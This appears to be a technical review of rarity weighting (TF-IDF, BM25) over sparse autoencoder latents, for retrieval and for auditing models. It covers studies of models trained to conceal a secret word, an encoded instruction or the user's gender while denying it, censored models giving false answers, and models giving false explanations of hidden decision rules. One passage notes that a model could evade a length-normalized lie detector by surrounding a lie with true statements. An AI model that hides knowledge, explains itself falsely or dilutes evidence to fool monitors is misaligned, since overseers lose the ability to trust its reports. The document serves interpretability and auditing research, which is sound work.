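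The default $k_1$ for words is therefore arbitrary for latents. *Latent Terms* takes the square root of each latent's summed activation and uses a default $k_1$ of 8, which puts the halfway point at a sum of 64, a number that has no meaning for another SAE. Dividing each latent's activations by its typical non-zero activation in the reference corpus would be more portable. However, this treats a latent that is always faint like one that is always strong, and the typical value is unreliable for a latent seen on only three prompts. Counting active tokens instead of adding up activations would restore a natural unit, but it would treat faint and strong activations alike.

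The scale of the activations also matters because saturation makes scores depend less on activation and more on rarity. In the earlier example, TF-IDF scored latent C (three prompts, activation 1.5) 13% higher than latent B (1,000 prompts, activation 3). With $k_1 = 1.2$ and the same IDFs, BM25 gives C 12.7 and B 7.2, a lead of 76%. As activations grow relative to $k_1$, the ranking approaches one by IDF alone, so for an SAE with large activations, BM25 at its default settings would rank the latents active on a prompt almost entirely by rarity.

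### Tokens, prompts and the choice of document

The IDF in the formula depends on what counts as a document. For latents, that could be a token, a sentence, a prompt or a whole conversation. A latent active on one token in 1,000 has a token-level IDF of 6.9. If its activations were independent, it would appear in 39% of 500-token documents, for an IDF of 0.93, and in 99.3% of 5,000-token transcripts, for an IDF of 0.007. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) reports that its image search failed almost completely when too many latents could be active on each patch of an image, and attributes the failure to this kind of loss of contrast.

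Independence is the worst case, or close to it. If the same latent were active in runs of 50 tokens, each inside one document, it would appear in only 1% of the 500-token documents and have an IDF of 4.6. A second latent, active on one token in 10,000 but scattered at random, would appear in 4.9% of them, for an IDF of 3.0. The second latent is active on a tenth as many tokens but appears in almost five times as many documents. The choice of what counts as a document can therefore reverse a ranking by rarity.

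Real latents probably differ considerably in how much they cluster. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a latent had been active, the model's activations stayed closer than usual to its direction on the following tokens, for a time that varied widely between latents. The effect faded faster in text spliced together from unrelated sentences, so part of it depends on the wider context. The lingering signal may be too weak to activate the latent again, but it makes independence between tokens hard to believe. *Priors in Time* (2025) identifies a similar assumption in the usual SAE training objective, which treats latents as independent from one token to the next.

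Researchers can avoid guessing by measuring document frequency directly, in units of the length they intend to score.

### One sentence in a long answer

Scoring a prompt with BM25 requires pooling each latent's activations across tokens into one number. The sum is the closest equivalent of a word count. The mean is the sum divided by the prompt's length, and the maximum keeps only the largest activation. Within a single prompt, the sum and the mean rank latents identically, but the maximum can reverse the order. In the earlier 100-token prompt, the latent at 5 on every token has a sum of 500 and a maximum of 5, while the latent at 60 on three tokens has a sum of 180 and a maximum of 60.

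*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) notes that a mean can't distinguish a steady moderate activation from an occasional spike. Which matters more depends on the task. *CASPER* (2025), a search system for scientific papers, takes the maximum for individual words but the sum for research concepts, since a concept tends to recur throughout a paper about it. *Latent Terms* also found that sums worked slightly better than maxima. A brief lie, unlike a paper's topic, may appear in only one part of an answer. The closest comparison is in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which pools a model's activations directly, without an SAE, to detect environmental, social and governance content. The maximum did best on the two harder tasks, social and governance, possibly because they contained only a few strong signals. But the maximum is also more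 sensitive to outliers, and a long answer is more likely to contain a stray activation.

Length normalization involves the same choice. With $b = 1$, a BM25 score based on sums depends only on the mean activation, and with $b = 0$ it depends only on the sum. Robertson and Walker offered two explanations for why documents differ in length. Under the "Verbosity hypothesis", a long document covers the same material as a short one in more words, so a search engine should discount its term counts. Under the "Scope hypothesis", a long document covers more material, like several short documents joined together, so the search engine should not discount them. Robertson and Walker based their formula on the Verbosity hypothesis and reported little progress with the Scope hypothesis.

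Flattery spread evenly through an answer fits the first hypothesis. An answer eight times as long has eight times the total activation but is no more flattering, and full normalization gives both answers the same score. A single false sentence fits the second hypothesis. Suppose the sentence produces a summed activation of 3 and answers average 250 tokens. Lucene's default settings multiply the latent's IDF by 1.57 in an answer of average length, but by only 0.63 in a 2,000-token answer. A model could therefore lower its score for lying by surrounding the lie with true statements. BM25 applies one value of $b$ to every term, so it can't suit both behaviors.

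The problem is milder when ranking latents within one answer, because the length is the same for every latent. A long answer only raises the effective $k_1$, from 1.2 to 7.5 in this case, which gives activation strength more influence relative to rarity.

Robertson and Walker suggest searching short passages instead of whole documents when documents cover many topics. For latents, this would mean dividing both the answers and the reference corpus into passages of, say, 25 tokens, and keeping each latent's highest passage score. The latent active on one token in 1,000 would then have an IDF of 3.7, assuming independence, and padding elsewhere in the answer would no longer dilute a false sentence. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) builds the passage into the SAE by averaging the model's activations over a stretch of text and learning one set of latents for the average. That fixes the unit for counting,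 but a lie much shorter than the stretch is diluted before the SAE encodes it. Short passages can also miss deception that consists of a contradiction between two distant parts of an answer, each of which looks innocent alone.

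## Retrieval experiments that treat features as words

The most direct test of the analogy is to build a search engine that uses latents as words. Three research groups have done this, two for text and one for images. Yang and colleagues used latents in a similar way to match items between systems of notation. All four groups weighted latents by rarity, but only Yang and colleagues tested the weighting separately from the rest of the scoring formula, so their results are the most informative about IDF itself.

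### Word-like frequencies

Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Plotting frequency against rank with logarithms on both axes gives roughly a straight line with a slope of −1. A few words appear in almost every document and most appear in very few, so IDFs vary widely.

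Latents follow a similar pattern. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They counted how often each latent was active over 100,000 tokens of new text. In the middle of the ranking, the slope was between −1.00 and −1.20. The rarest latents were active less often than a straight line would predict. *Latent Terms* found a roughly similar curve for a retrieval model. That curve starts with a group of latents that are active almost everywhere, then falls more gently than the curve for words.

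For images, Han and colleagues report steeper slopes than for words, from −1.20 to −2.32 across seven collections. Fewer than 2% of the latents in use appeared in more than half of the images. Much of this rarity comes from a filter they applied before measuring, which kept only the 16 strongest latents in each image, rather than from the SAE. Before filtering, about 3,100 of the 18,432 latents (17%) were active in a typical image, and a latent present in 17% of images has an IDF of only 1.8.

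A skewed distribution means that IDF can change a ranking a lot, but it doesn't show that the change is an improvement. Peter and Søgaard used the same skew for the opposite purpose. To shrink an SAE while still reconstructing the model's activations well, they kept the latents with the highest average squared activation. Their second choice was to rank latents by how often they were active, most frequent first. Common latents are the valuable ones for reconstruction, so weighting by rarity has to be justified by results on the task at hand, not by Zipf's law alone.

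### Search engines with latents for words

*Latent Terms* leaves existing retrieval models unchanged and trains an SAE on each model's activations. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token. The method then scores documents with BM25. The main test was BEIR, a standard set of 15 search tasks. Its measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

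The effect of replacing a retrieval model's own scoring method with BM25 over latents depended on the model. The average score rose from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever, an older model, and from 0.521 to 0.526 for Nomic, a stronger one. It fell from 0.547 to 0.500 for GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares texts token by token. BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. Nomic's small gain depends on tuning BM25's constants for each dataset. On the 14 datasets with untuned results, untuned BM25 over latents averaged 0.527, and Nomic's own method averaged 0.530.

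The largest gain was on LIMIT, a test designed to be hard for models that compress each document into one list of numbers. Contriever's own scoring placed 2.65% of the relevant documents in the top 20, compared with 51% for BM25 over Contriever's latents and 95% for BM25 over words.

It is unclear how much of this is due to IDF. On five BEIR datasets, replacing BM25 with a plain dot product, which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results, cut Nomic's average from 0.582 to 0.381. But the dot product lacks saturation and length normalization as well as IDF. In a separate experiment, deleting the most frequent 1% of latents lowered search quality by 1.0% on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, and deleting the most frequent 10% lowered it by 8.3%. Search quality also fell when Spärck Jones deleted frequent words.

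With BERT, an older language model not trained for search, the method averaged only 0.245, far below BM25 on words. The researchers conclude that the necessary structure comes from retrieval training, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply BM25 to general language models. Yang and colleagues got good results from general models, though with a different formula and different tasks, so BERT's failure may not be typical.

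*Decoding Dense Embeddings* applies an SAE to SimLM, a retrieval model that turns each passage into a single list of 768 numbers. The SAE has 24,576 latents and encodes the whole passage at once, so no pooling across tokens is needed. A latent's document frequency $n$ is the number of passages that activate it, out of $N$ = 8.8 million, and its IDF is $\log\frac{N}{1+n}$.

In the study's example about the cost of living in the 1960s, the generic latent for definitions had an activation of 4.943, and the one for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 had 0.903. Multiplying by IDF changed these to 0.00 and 5.801. If the logarithms are natural, the first latent is active on practically every passage in the collection and the second on about one in 600. The researchers also gave six graduate students the descriptions of a passage's latents with their IDF-weighted activations, and asked them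 to pick the passage from a set of ten. The students chose correctly in 94.3% of 600 trials. This is good evidence that latents can identify a passage, but we don't know how much IDF helped because the study had no comparable trial with unweighted activations.

The study did make such a comparison for search, using mean reciprocal rank. This measure takes 1 divided by the rank of the correct result for each query, then averages over all queries, so a system that always ranked the correct result second would score 0.5. On MS MARCO, counting only the top ten results, the best version of the BM25-style formula scored 0.368 and a plain dot product of the same latents scored 0.316. SimLM's own method scored 0.411, and BM25 on words scored 0.183. As in *Latent Terms*, the dot product leaves out saturation and length normalization as well as IDF.

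Han and colleagues used SigLIP2, an image model that divides each picture into 729 patches. They summed each latent's activations over the patches, kept the 16 largest sums, and applied BM25. They then tested whether this method could find another image of the same kind, such as the same bird species or car model. The first result was correct 72% of the time on average, compared with 86% for SigLIP2's own method. BM25 was more useful as a quick first pass, since at least 99.3% of searches had a correct image in the top 200.

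Replacing BM25 with a dot product changed the accuracy of the first result by 2% or less on most of the seven collections. Han and colleagues explain that keeping only the 16 strongest latents per image had already suppressed the common ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a latent that is strong in every image would pass this filter. The filter may mainly remove latents that are faintly active in many images. Since a simple cutoff on activation strength made BM25, with its IDF, nearly redundant, researchers looking for safety-relevant latents could try such a cutoff first.

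### Separating the weighting from the dictionary

Yang and colleagues' method, SAE-IDF, takes an item from one system and ranks candidates from another. The item's counterpart should come first. For example, the item might be an Olympiad problem written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the candidates problems written in Metamath, which uses a very different notation. The 12 tasks of this kind cover formal mathematics, program code, table columns, knowledge graphs (databases of entities and their relations), and vocabularies in different languages or branches of biology.

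A general language model, Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B, reads each item in its usual context. An SAE with 131,072 latents encodes the activations at the item's own tokens, and the method averages each latent's activation over those tokens. It then multiplies the average $a_i$ by an IDF that can't fall below zero:

$$w_i = a_i \cdot \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items in the reference corpus, usually the candidates themselves, and $n_i$ is the number of items that activate latent $i$. The method ranks candidates by the cosine between the two weighted lists, which is a dot product adjusted for the size of each list. Because the method weights both lists by IDF, a shared latent's contribution to the cosine grows with the square of its IDF. At equal activations, a latent with an IDF of 5 counts 2,500 times as much as one with an IDF of 0.1. BM25 applies the IDF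 only once, so it would count the first latent 50 times as much as the second.

Yang and colleagues tested both the weighting and the learned dictionary. Removing the weighting leaves the SAE's plain average activations. To test the dictionary, they replaced it with 131,072 random directions and set a threshold so that about as many were active per token, on average, as in the real SAE. The baseline is the dense state, which is the model's own activations averaged over the same tokens. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for eight of the tasks with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the "words" column shows the best of several methods that match the text itself.

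| Task | Words | Dense state | Latents, no IDF | Random dictionary with IDF | Latents with IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.865 | **0.961** |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | **0.661** |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | **0.898** |
| Program code, 7 languages | **0.468** | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
| Table columns | – | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.647 | **0.856** |
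| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.797 | **0.962** |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | **0.754** |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.788 | **0.886** |

Neither SAE latents nor IDF weighting is enough by itself. Unweighted latents did worse than the dense state on 15 of 18 comparisons and were at most 0.012 better on the other three. The random dictionary with IDF did worse than the dense state on every task. For HOL Light, adding IDF to the random dictionary lowered its score from 0.484 to 0.349. So rare activity isn't informative in itself, and IDF seems to need latents that represent something. The random dictionary is an imperfect control because it matched only the average number of active latents. The median token activated 50 random directions, while the average was 123. But its scores are so far below those of the real SAE with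 IDF, particularly in mathematics, that this mismatch probably doesn't explain the difference.

The study also gives strong evidence that common latents outweigh the others when a method compares whole texts. In correct matches without weighting, the small minority of latents active on more than 1% of the tokens in the Pile accounted for 56% to 91% of the cosine, depending on the task. With IDF, they accounted for 0% to 6%. For the Chinese word for "fee", IDF raised the correct English phrase from 40th place to first, and a latent for fees and payment structures accounted for 88% of the cosine.

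This is weaker evidence that the rarest latents are the best ones. On the task where IDF helped most, Lean 4 to Metamath, latents active on less than 0.1% of Pile tokens supplied 31% of the weighted cosine, and latents active on more than 1% supplied 2%. About two thirds came from latents in between, which fits Church and Gale's conjecture that the best keywords are words of medium frequency. But for knowledge graphs and vocabularies, the rarest group supplied 87% to 94%, often through one or two latents.

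Simpler corrections for common activity sometimes worked as well as SAE-IDF. When Yang and colleagues removed the direction along which the dense state varies most, the Chinese-to-English score rose from 0.650 to 0.760, slightly above SAE-IDF, but the Metamath score fell to 0.151. Another correction, whitening, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It slightly outperformed SAE-IDF on both knowledge-graph tasks, but it reached only 0.465 on Metamath and fell to 0.136 on the Chinese terms. SAE-IDF was the most consistent of these methods, and it also lets a person see which latents produced a match.

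### The choice of reference corpus

In most of these experiments, Yang and colleagues counted document frequencies over the items they were matching. They also tried a general-purpose IDF based on how often each latent is active in the Pile. It did worse on every task, usually by a little, but on Metamath the score fell from 0.661 to 0.190. They attribute this drop to latents that are rare on the web but present in nearly every formal proof, so counts from the Pile don't show that they are generic.

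The unit of counting may also have contributed, since the Pile figures are shares of tokens and the original IDF counts whole items. Counting across 3,000 other Metamath theorems, which changes the corpus but still counts whole items, gave 0.588. For HOL Light, counting across a library of similar theorems worked as well as counting across the candidates themselves (0.906 compared with 0.898). A researcher studying chat transcripts would therefore do better to count across other chat transcripts than to reuse the activation densities published with an SAE.

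### Where the gain is small or absent

A separate set of 78 runs varied the layer, the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the model. In every run, IDF improved on unweighted latents for Metamath and HOL Light, by between 0.11 and 0.66. It still helped with 276 latents active per token, whereas in Han and colleagues' image search, the share of correct first results fell from 51% with 16 latents active per patch to 4% with 128. Dictionary size probably explains the difference, since 128 latents were nearly 3% of the dictionary in the image experiment, while 276 are 0.2% of Gemma's.

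The Metamath result for Gemma is an extreme case. With Llama-3.1-8B, unweighted latents already scored 0.675 on the same task, and IDF raised this to 0.787. IDF did not help on program code, where Llama scored 0.448 without it, 0.442 with it and 0.451 with the dense state. When matching classes between two knowledge graphs, NELL and DBpedia, Llama's latents scored 0.009 higher than its dense state, well within the margin of error. On anatomy, SAE-IDF scored 0.844, significantly below the 0.871 from removing one direction from the dense state.

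The gain for Gemma is also small on program code, from 0.449 to 0.464. Programmers tend to keep the same variable names when they translate a program, so matching words already works well. Word matching also did well on Metamath, where TF-IDF on words, which uses rarity weighting too, scored 0.615. Latents scored 0.046 higher, a barely significant difference. BM25 on the same words scored only 0.187, which suggests that the form of the scoring rule can matter as much as the choice between words and latents.

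Rarity weighting also can't supply information that the latents lack. On three tasks that matched different notations for the same molecule, no method scored above 0.03, apparently because the model can't read the structure from the text. Some errors come from the weighted latents themselves. SAE-IDF matched the Chinese for "has first name" to "has name" because both candidates shared a latent described as "variable names in programming code". In a random sample of 50 failures, the latents behind the wrong matches had the same mix of description types as the latents shared with the correct answers, and about 62% were concepts. A latent with a sensible description can therefore make a large weighted contribution without being the relevant one.

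### From matching texts to finding a behavior

In all four studies, a method succeeds if it finds the right document, image or item. None of the tasks concerns deception, refusal or any other model behavior. The item being matched also supplies the query terms, and a search for a behavior has no such terms.

The studies also only read activations, without ablation or steering. The latent for fees explains why the method matched two texts, but the match doesn't show that the model uses this latent when it generates text about fees.

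Search also favors latents that capture what makes a text distinctive, which is often its topic. *Latent Terms* had a language model sort its latents into types, and more than half were about broad topics, while a third tracked particular words. A researcher studying lies wants a latent that is active on lies about many topics. Suppose one transcript contains a lie about a refund, another an honest answer about a refund, and a third a lie about a car's mileage. In a corpus of 100,000 transcripts, a latent for refunds is active on 100 and a latent for dishonesty on 1,000, so their IDFs are 6.9 and 4.6. If both latents are equally strong wherever they are active, the refund latent adds more than twice as much to SAE-IDF's similarity score as the dishonesty latent. Other things being equal, the method would match the lie about the refund to the honest answer rather than to the other lie, which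 helps someone looking for information about refunds but not someone looking for lies.

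## Rarity weighting in tests with hidden knowledge and hidden rules

Yang and colleagues showed that IDF helps latents match texts, but that is a different task from finding what a model conceals. A more relevant test is to train a model to hide something the experimenters know, then see whether a ranked list of latents helps anyone find it. Two research groups have run this test using TF-IDF to rank latents. One hid facts in models, such as a secret word, and the other hid decision rules. Only the second group directly compared TF-IDF with ranking by raw activation, and TF-IDF did no better.

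### Guessing a model's secret

In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues released three kinds of model that use a secret while denying that they have one:

- **Secret word.** The model gives hints about a word (gold, moon or flag) without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in its prompt or training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.
- **Encoded instruction.** The model receives a question together with a second instruction in Base64, which turns text into a jumble of letters and digits. It obeys the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal what it says.
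- **User's gender.** The model answers as if it knew that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing.

The encoded-instruction model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and the others are versions of Gemma 2 9B. A smaller language model, the auditor, is told what kind of secret to look for and tries to guess it from one exchange. It gets one guess for the word or the gender and five for the instruction. For the instruction, GPT-4 rates how close the best guess is in meaning to the real one.

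To help the auditor, the researchers give it a list of latents ranked by

$$\text{score}_j = \bar{a}_j \,\log\frac{1}{d_j}$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$ over a set of chosen tokens and $d_j$ is its activation density. This is TF-IDF with tokens in place of documents.

The researchers chose tokens where they expected the secret to show up. They used the markers that open the assistant's turn for the secret word, the tokens of the encoded text for the instruction, and first-person pronouns such as "my" in the user's question for gender. The auditor then saw either written descriptions of the top latents or the words whose representations lie closest to the latents' directions.

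The table gives the auditor's scores in percent. Ordinary prompts are everyday questions or requests for a hint, while direct prompts are demands for the secret. The logit lens and activation similarity read words from the model's activations without an SAE. Prefilling and user persona sampling are black-box methods, which use only the model's text.

| Auditor's extra information | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
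|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Latents, as descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Latents, as words | 84.7 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Activation similarity | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Prefilling | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

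Latents helped in most settings. For gender, their descriptions raised the auditor's score from chance (50%) to about 86%, well ahead of the other methods that use the model's internals. Black-box methods did better still, and on the encoded instruction they scored more than twice as high as the latents. Almost nothing worked on direct requests for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without representing the word, in which case ranking latents can't reveal it.

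All of these SAE results come from the weighted ranking, with no unweighted version for comparison. They show that a TF-IDF list can be useful, but not that the rarity weight made it useful.

The setup suggests that the rarity weight had little influence in the gender test, where the SAE did best. The auditor received 200 latents per question. A typical question, "How can I improve my posture while I work at a desk?", has three first-person pronouns. If about 114 latents are active at each token, as in Yang and colleagues' SAE for Gemma-2-9B, at most 342 different latents are active on the three pronouns, and the list contains more than half of them under any ranking. The auditor then kept only the descriptions that concerned gender. The ranking still determined their order, and the auditor had instructions to give earlier descriptions more weight. The presentation of the latents clearly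 mattered, since the auditor scored 85.4% with descriptions and 57.6% with words on ordinary prompts.

For the encoded instruction, the auditor saw only five latents per token, so how the latents were ranked mattered more. But the researchers also dropped every latent with an activation below 3. A cutoff on activation strength made IDF nearly redundant in Han and colleagues' image search, and this one may also have made IDF less important.

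In one published list, from a model whose secret word is "gold", five of the first 18 descriptions mention gold, the earliest in third place. A latent for technical discussions of artificial intelligence ranks first and one for programming syntax second. Latents for blank spaces, quotations and the punctuation at the end of sentences appear further down, though a rarity weight should keep them off the list.

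The choice of reference corpus may explain some of this. The activations come from the markers that open the assistant's turn, which occur in every chat but hardly ever in ordinary text. A latent that is active on every such marker can therefore have a tiny density in ordinary text despite being common in chats. The artificial intelligence latent could be an example, since "ChatGPT" and "GPT" are among the words closest to it. Measuring density over other chats would give such a latent a low weight.

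As a control, the researchers also took latents from the original model, before it had learned any secret. With descriptions of these latents, the auditor's success rate at identifying the secret word on ordinary prompts fell from 42.1% to 19.0%. A ranking produces a top 50 even when there is nothing to find, and in this case giving the auditor an irrelevant list was worse than giving it no list.

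### An earlier study that ranked by raw activation

Five months earlier, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had tested 20 secret-word models, each with a different noun, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They ranked latents by average activation over the model's response, without a rarity weight. The top latent stood for the secret word in 12.0% of attempts, and one of the top five did in 35.0%. They suggested that dropping latents with high activation density might improve these rates.

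The October study did weight by density, and its auditor found the word 84.7% of the time when it saw the latents as words. The weight may not explain the difference between the studies, because success with the logit lens, which involves no rarity weight in either study, also rose, from 16.5% to 84.0%. Something else must explain that rise, and it could explain the SAE's as well.

The May and October studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the weight. In May, the researchers took the guess straight from the top latent, using a table of which latent stood for which word. In October, a language model read 50 latents with five words each, alongside the exchange itself, and the exchange alone was enough for a 42.1% success rate. The researchers also switched from 20 secret words to three, and from the whole response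 to the opening markers of the assistant's turn. They also mixed the secret-word training data with ten times as much unrelated chat, which probably made the October task harder, because methods based on the model's internals had been unrealistically effective in a draft without this change.

Researchers have kept using versions of the score. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, study Chinese models that already give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers didn't have to train them to be dishonest. Their version subtracts a latent's average activation before applying the rarity weight. A latent that is equally strong everywhere then scores close to zero whatever its density, so the weight makes less difference. The methods that most reliably produced true answers,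 such as showing the model examples of truthful answers, don't use latents.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instead adds a frequency cutoff. Its SAE baseline first lists latents active on less than 1% of tokens, ranked by TF-IDF, and adds more common ones only if there is room. As in Yang and colleagues' dictionary, more than 90% of the latents are that rare, so the cutoff removes the generic ones but barely narrows the search among the rest.

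### Planted decision rules

The best controlled evidence comes from Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its brand, price and condition, and outputs yes or no on whether to buy it. The other scenarios involve choosing a movie and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts. A one-fact rule might be to buy every used car and no new ones.

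Some of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated facts, and some learned no explanation. This design addresses a weakness of many interpretability tests. If an auditor can learn a model's rule just by asking it, a tool that appears to reveal the rule may have added nothing.

For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten random examples with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one interpretability tool on the same examples. From these, it writes a guess at the model's rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that guess to 90 new examples, and accuracy is the share on which its decisions match the model's. Only the tool's output varies, so any difference in accuracy should come from the tool.

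The table covers the car and movie scenarios, the only ones in which the researchers tried TF-IDF. Relevance patching, an attribution method, estimates how much each part of the input influenced the answer. The columns refer to what the models had learned to say about their decisions. GPT-5.1 didn't see these explanations in any row.

| Tool | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
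|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Latents ranked by raw activation | 73.4% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Latents ranked by TF-IDF | 72.3% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| TF-IDF, keeping descriptions that match keywords | 73.6% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Relevance patching | 78.8% | 79.1% | 77.4% |

TF-IDF never beat raw activation. Among the models without explanations, it was behind by 0.6 to 1.9 points for rules of every size. These gaps are small compared with the 90% confidence intervals of about ±2.9 points, so TF-IDF probably did little harm. The intervals for TF-IDF, raw activation and no tool all overlap heavily. Only relevance patching has an interval that doesn't overlap with TF-IDF's (76.2% to 81.4%, against 69.4% to 75.2%).

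Zhong and colleagues tested every tool on the same models and examples, so comparing the tools on each model might reveal a smaller difference than these intervals can. Even so, the results make a large benefit from rarity weighting unlikely on this task.

### Which fact is present and which fact matters

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues looked at what the tools' scores depend on. They took 80 car models and the five facts with only two possible values: brand, color, drivetrain, interior and condition. They gave each fact a score for each example. With the SAE tools, this score was the total for the listed latents whose descriptions mention that fact.

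They then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could predict from which fact each score belonged to. If "condition" always scored 100 and "color" always scored 0, the fact alone would predict every score, and the scores would be useless for finding the rule because they would be the same for every model. Next, they added the fact's value, such as new or used, and then whether the fact was part of the model's rule. To find the rule, an auditor needs the additional variation that this last step predicts.

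| Tool | Which fact it is | Added by its value | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents by raw activation | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Latents by TF-IDF | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |

Rarity weighting with TF-IDF moved the scores in the wrong direction. The identity of the fact explained a third of the variation in TF-IDF scores, compared with a tenth for raw activation. Whether the fact mattered explained almost none of the variation in TF-IDF scores, compared with 2% for raw activation. In a separate test covering all ten facts, TF-IDF scores separated the facts in the rule from the others about as well as random guessing would.

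Descriptions in the TF-IDF lists mentioned a car's condition an average of 110 times when the rule ignored it and 123 times when the rule used it. They mentioned the interior an average of 17 times when the rule ignored it and 16 times when the rule used it. An auditor relying on these counts would suspect that every model's rule used condition. For color, weighting seems to have removed a useful clue. The raw lists averaged 2.6 mentions of color when the rule used it and none otherwise, while the TF-IDF lists never mentioned it.

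The weight can't supply the missing information because it doesn't depend on a model's rule. A latent's density comes from a general corpus, so its weight is the same for all 80 models, although their rules differ. Any part of the score that depends on the rule must come from the activation. A rarity weight can at most reduce the noise from generic latents, and in this test it may have added noise. Latents for cars and for the condition of goods are rare in general text, so they receive high weights, but they are active on every example here.

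Computing the weights over car descriptions would fix only part of this. A latent active on every car would then have a weight of zero. But if half of the cars are second-hand, a latent for second-hand cars would have a weight of 0.69 whether or not a car's condition affects the model's output.

### A used BMW

Zhong and colleagues print the tools' outputs for one model that answers yes for used cars and no for new ones. The example is a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259, and the model answers yes. A keyword filter cut the full list of latents from about 520 to 137, and the table shows some of the remaining latents from two of the model's 26 layers. Each latent's rarity weight is its score divided by its activation.

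| Layer | Latent's description, shortened | Activation | Rarity weight | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Affirmative answers | 13.4 | 5.4 | 72.3 |
| 18 | **Condition** | 6.0 | 6.8 | 40.6 |
| 18 | Model year | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.3 |
| 18 | Car brands and models | 5.8 | 5.9 | 34.4 |
| 23 | Specific car models and features | 25.1 | 6.9 | 172.1 |
| 23 | BMW | 14.9 | 6.8 | 101.2 |
| 23 | Automobile safety | 11.5 | 6.3 | 72.2 |
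| 23 | Vehicle names | 9.1 | 6.3 | 57.6 |

The list contains a latent for condition, the only fact that matters, but its score is almost the same as the model year latent's and less than half the BMW latent's. An auditor can't tell from the scores which of these latents affected the answer.

The rarity weight hardly affects the order of the eight latents shown here either. All eight are rare, with weights between 5.4 and 6.9, while their activations differ by a factor of more than four. Within each layer, sorting by raw activation gives the same order as sorting by TF-IDF. The weight may still have kept some very common latents off the full list.

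For the same car, relevance patching gives condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by price with 6.82 and model year with 4.80. Color comes last with 0.91. Condition's lead over price is narrow, but GPT-5.1 receives such scores for ten cars and can look for the fact that repeatedly scores highest.

### How much the result says about rarity

Ranking latents by attribution didn't help in Pando either. Attribution worked well on the input text, but when Zhong and colleagues used it to rank latents, accuracy was 74.5%, about the same as with no tool. For the BMW, the last-layer latents it ranked highest had descriptions such as artistic expression and legal standards. The problem may therefore be the dictionary or the descriptions rather than the ranking. In a separate experiment, a coding agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve on the researchers' tools. It tried latents ranked in the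 ordinary way, by TF-IDF, and by attribution, and discarded all three.

One possible reason for the poor result is that the SAE was trained on other text before the model learned its rule, so it may have no latent for "this car should be bought because it is used". Zhong and colleagues tested a related explanation, that fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations away from those the SAE was trained on. They mixed general text into the fine-tuning data to limit the shift, but the SAE method they tested, which ranks latents by attribution, still did about as well as no tool. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned models might do better.

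The models are also small, with about two billion parameters, and the rules are artificial. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is reasonable for interpretability tools in general but weaker for rarity weighting, which is meant to exploit rarity. The models apply their rules to every example and say yes about half the time, so the behavior isn't rare. A model that lied in one conversation out of a thousand would be a fairer test, provided the auditor had a transcript of the lie. Neither Pando nor the secret-guessing study includes such a rare behavior.

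### An audit without rarity weights

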